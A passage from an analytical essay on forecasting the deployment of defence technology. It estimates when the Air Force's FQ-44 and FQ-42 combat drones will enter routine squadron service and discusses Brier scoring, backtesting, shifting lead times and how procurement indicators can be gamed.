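Secrecy makes it hard to check whether either forecast came true. Preferably, an official would agree beforehand to confirm the result either way. Otherwise, the forecaster could accept an official statement or an audit as proof and void the question if neither appears. The resolved questions would then include too many successes, because officials announce successes more readily than failures.

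### An autonomous drone

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, Anduril's Fury (FQ-44) and General Atomics' Vengeance (FQ-42), are a real case with more evidence. The question is whether an ordinary squadron, not a test or experimental unit, will fly either drone in its routine duties for three months, starting by 31 December 2029.

The date needs care because a year makes a large difference for an aircraft programme. The Air Force aims to deliver a substantial operational capability "before the end of the decade", according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44 CCA Begins Testing with U.S. Air Force Experimental Operations Unit* (2026). Some people would read that as the end of 2029 and others as the end of 2030.

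Several signals favour deployment. The Air Force awarded the production contracts early and plans to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. The contracts cover the first three production lots. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that the Air Force had invited all five original bidders to compete again. The contracts therefore reflect a fresh decision about which aircraft were ready, rather than an automatic extension of the prototype work.

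Other large programmes have a less encouraging record. The Navy's MQ-25, an uncrewed carrier aircraft, is two and a half years late in reaching initial operational capability, the point at which a first unit can use a system (Army Times, 2026). Design changes after testing could delay it further.

Suppose the drones have a 90 percent chance of eventually entering regular service, and that without any delay a squadron could start in the middle of 2028, 18 months before the deadline. With a delay like the MQ-25's, it would miss the deadline by a year. If the chance of a delay shorter than 18 months is 60 percent, the forecast is 0.90 × 0.60, or 54 percent. All three inputs are judgements, and the start date matters most.

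| Event by 31 December 2029 | Forecast |
|---|---|
| A squadron flies either drone in its routine duties | 54% |
| A squadron flies Anduril's Fury in its routine duties | 48% |
| The Air Force has received 150 of the drones | 30% |

The last forecast is lower because funding for purchases has only begun. The Air Force requested close to $1 billion to start buying the drones in fiscal year 2027, according to GovConWire's *GA-ASI, Anduril Awarded Air Force CCA Production Contracts*. The exact price is secret, but the official in charge put it below roughly $30 million per drone. At $30 million each, $1 billion would buy about 33 drones, and somewhat more if they are cheaper. Reaching 150 in time would require larger orders in the next year or two, because the drones also take time to build.

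In autumn 2026, the Air Force received a Vengeance at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada (Singsit, 2026, *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances*). In October, an F-22 pilot gave a Fury high-level orders in flight (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). A Vengeance then fired a missile from its internal weapons bay at a simulated target over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

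The 54 percent already allows for these events, and none of them deserves much extra weight. A programme heading for service in 2031 could have passed the same tests in the same months. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes the experimental unit's sorties at Edwards Air Force Base. These are closer to the outcome because they involve operators as well as test staff, but they are experiments and don't count as use under the definition.

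A more informative date comes in summer 2027. Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI are competing to supply the software that will control the drones' missions. By then, a supplier must meet the Air Force's standard for initial operational capability, and the Air Force plans to choose one main provider. Suppose 70 percent of programmes that will meet the 2029 deadline would make this choice on time, as would 35 percent of those that will miss it. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so an on-time choice would raise the forecast from 54 to 70 percent, and a late one would lower it to about 35 percent.

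### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score measures how close forecast probabilities came to what happened. It is the average squared difference between each probability and its outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. If a squadron is flying the drones in time, the 54 percent forecast scores (0.54 − 1)², or 0.21. If not, it scores 0.29. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

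A single Brier score is weak evidence of skill, because easy questions can produce a good one. If only 10 percent of technologies reach users, a forecaster who gives every technology a 10 percent chance will score 0.090 without knowing anything about them. It is more useful to compare two sets of forecasts on the same questions.

To test whether procurement records help predict deployment, a researcher could take a past date, such as 31 December 2022, and forecast from that point which technologies would be in use by the end of 2025. The list of technologies must come from a source that doesn't depend on government awards, such as a catalogue of commercial products, and must include technologies that later disappeared.

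One model would use only commercial adoption, such as the number of paying customers, and published AI capability, such as test results on the relevant task. A second model would use the same information plus the procurement records. The researcher would fit both models to older cases, freeze them, and compare their Brier scores on newer cases. If the second model scores no better, the records added nothing to the forecast beyond what commercial adoption and published capability already provided.

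The frozen data must contain only what was public on the freeze date, so the 90-day delay would exclude defence contracts signed after about 2 October 2022. If an AI model makes the forecasts, its training data must also end before the freeze date, or it may repeat outcomes from that data instead of forecasting them.

The test would need to be large. In the hypothetical case with a likelihood ratio of 4, the signal is fairly strong, but a forecaster who uses it correctly scores about 0.080, only 12 percent better than the constant forecast's 0.090. It would take roughly 300 technologies for the expected gap to reach twice its margin of random error. A trial with 50 products could detect only a much stronger signal, or one in a field where deployment is more common. Nobody appears to have published such a test for AI with security uses.

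### How AI progress weakens old lead times

Past lead times are useful only if the same things still cause the delays. Suppose a typical software tool once took 30 months from prototype agreement to regular use, with 12 months of building, eight of security approval, six of contracting and four of training. If AI coding tools halve the building time, the total falls by 20 percent, to 24 months, because the other 18 months depend on officials and users.

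Faster development may do little to speed up the deployment of large weapons when the delay lies elsewhere. GAO's 2026 annual assessment covered 104 of the Defense Department's most expensive programmes, and the average time to deliver a capability had risen since the year before, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to 'struggle' with key weapons development timelines* (2026). Old lead times are therefore still a reasonable guide for aircraft like the combat drones. They are probably too long for software that runs on existing computers, and forecasters should expect more cases in which use begins before any contract appears.

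Fast progress also makes any one product easier to replace. By the time Saltmarsh finishes its prototype, a general-purpose AI model may find boats just as well, and the Navy may lose interest in Saltmarsh but start using AI for the task sooner than expected. Past success rates would then overestimate the chance that the Navy deploys Saltmarsh's product and underestimate the chance that it uses AI to find boats. The Air Force has planned for such changes. It can buy mission software for its drones from any of six approved suppliers over six years, so an early award to one of them is weak evidence about whose software the drones will use in 2030.

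One remedy is to give recent cases more weight. Suppose that 10 of 50 comparable awards from 2018 led to use within two years, and 4 of 10 from 2024 did. Weighting all 60 equally gives an estimate of 23 percent. If a case loses half its weight every three years, the estimate in 2026 is 29 percent. With a shorter half-life, the estimate responds faster to change but is more erratic because it relies on fewer cases. The right half-life is unknown, so a forecaster can only try several and see which would have scored best on past questions.

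### When people know that the indicator is being watched

An indicator can lose its value once people have a reason to influence it. If officials earn praise for a high transition rate, they can sign small follow-on contracts or count catalogue listings. If investors reward companies for government awards, companies will seek awards that are easy to win for the publicity. Suppose these incentives raise the share of failed technologies with the signal in the hypothetical case from 15 to 30 percent. The likelihood ratio then falls from 4 to 2, and the forecast after a new signal is 18 percent instead of 31.

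A policy change can have the same effect even when nobody is trying to deceive. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made other transaction agreements the default way to buy under the department's software pathway. GovWin IQ's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* counted 2,069 awards and changes under such agreements in the third quarter of fiscal year 2025, up 12 percent from the quarter before. When an unusual kind of agreement becomes normal, its use is weaker evidence of how much a military office wants the product, so a likelihood ratio measured on agreements from 2019 would be too high.

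Concealment mainly reduces the share of successes that give a signal. If secrecy cuts that share from 60 to 30 percent and the false-alarm rate stays at 15 percent, the ratio again falls to 2. A missing signal also becomes weaker evidence against deployment, and would lower a 10 percent forecast to about 8 percent instead of 5. A rival government that knows outsiders count its tenders could also publish some for systems it doesn't plan to field.

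Signals that are hard to fake should be more reliable. An agency can announce a large contract ceiling without spending anything, but paying for licences year after year leaves it less money for other things. The Air Force's drone software contracts may provide an unusually good signal, because the service will pay a supplier's full licence fee only if the software gives pilots a combat capability that matches their needs and feedback. If public records list those payments separately, they would give some indication of what users thought of the software, which ordinary procurement data leave out.
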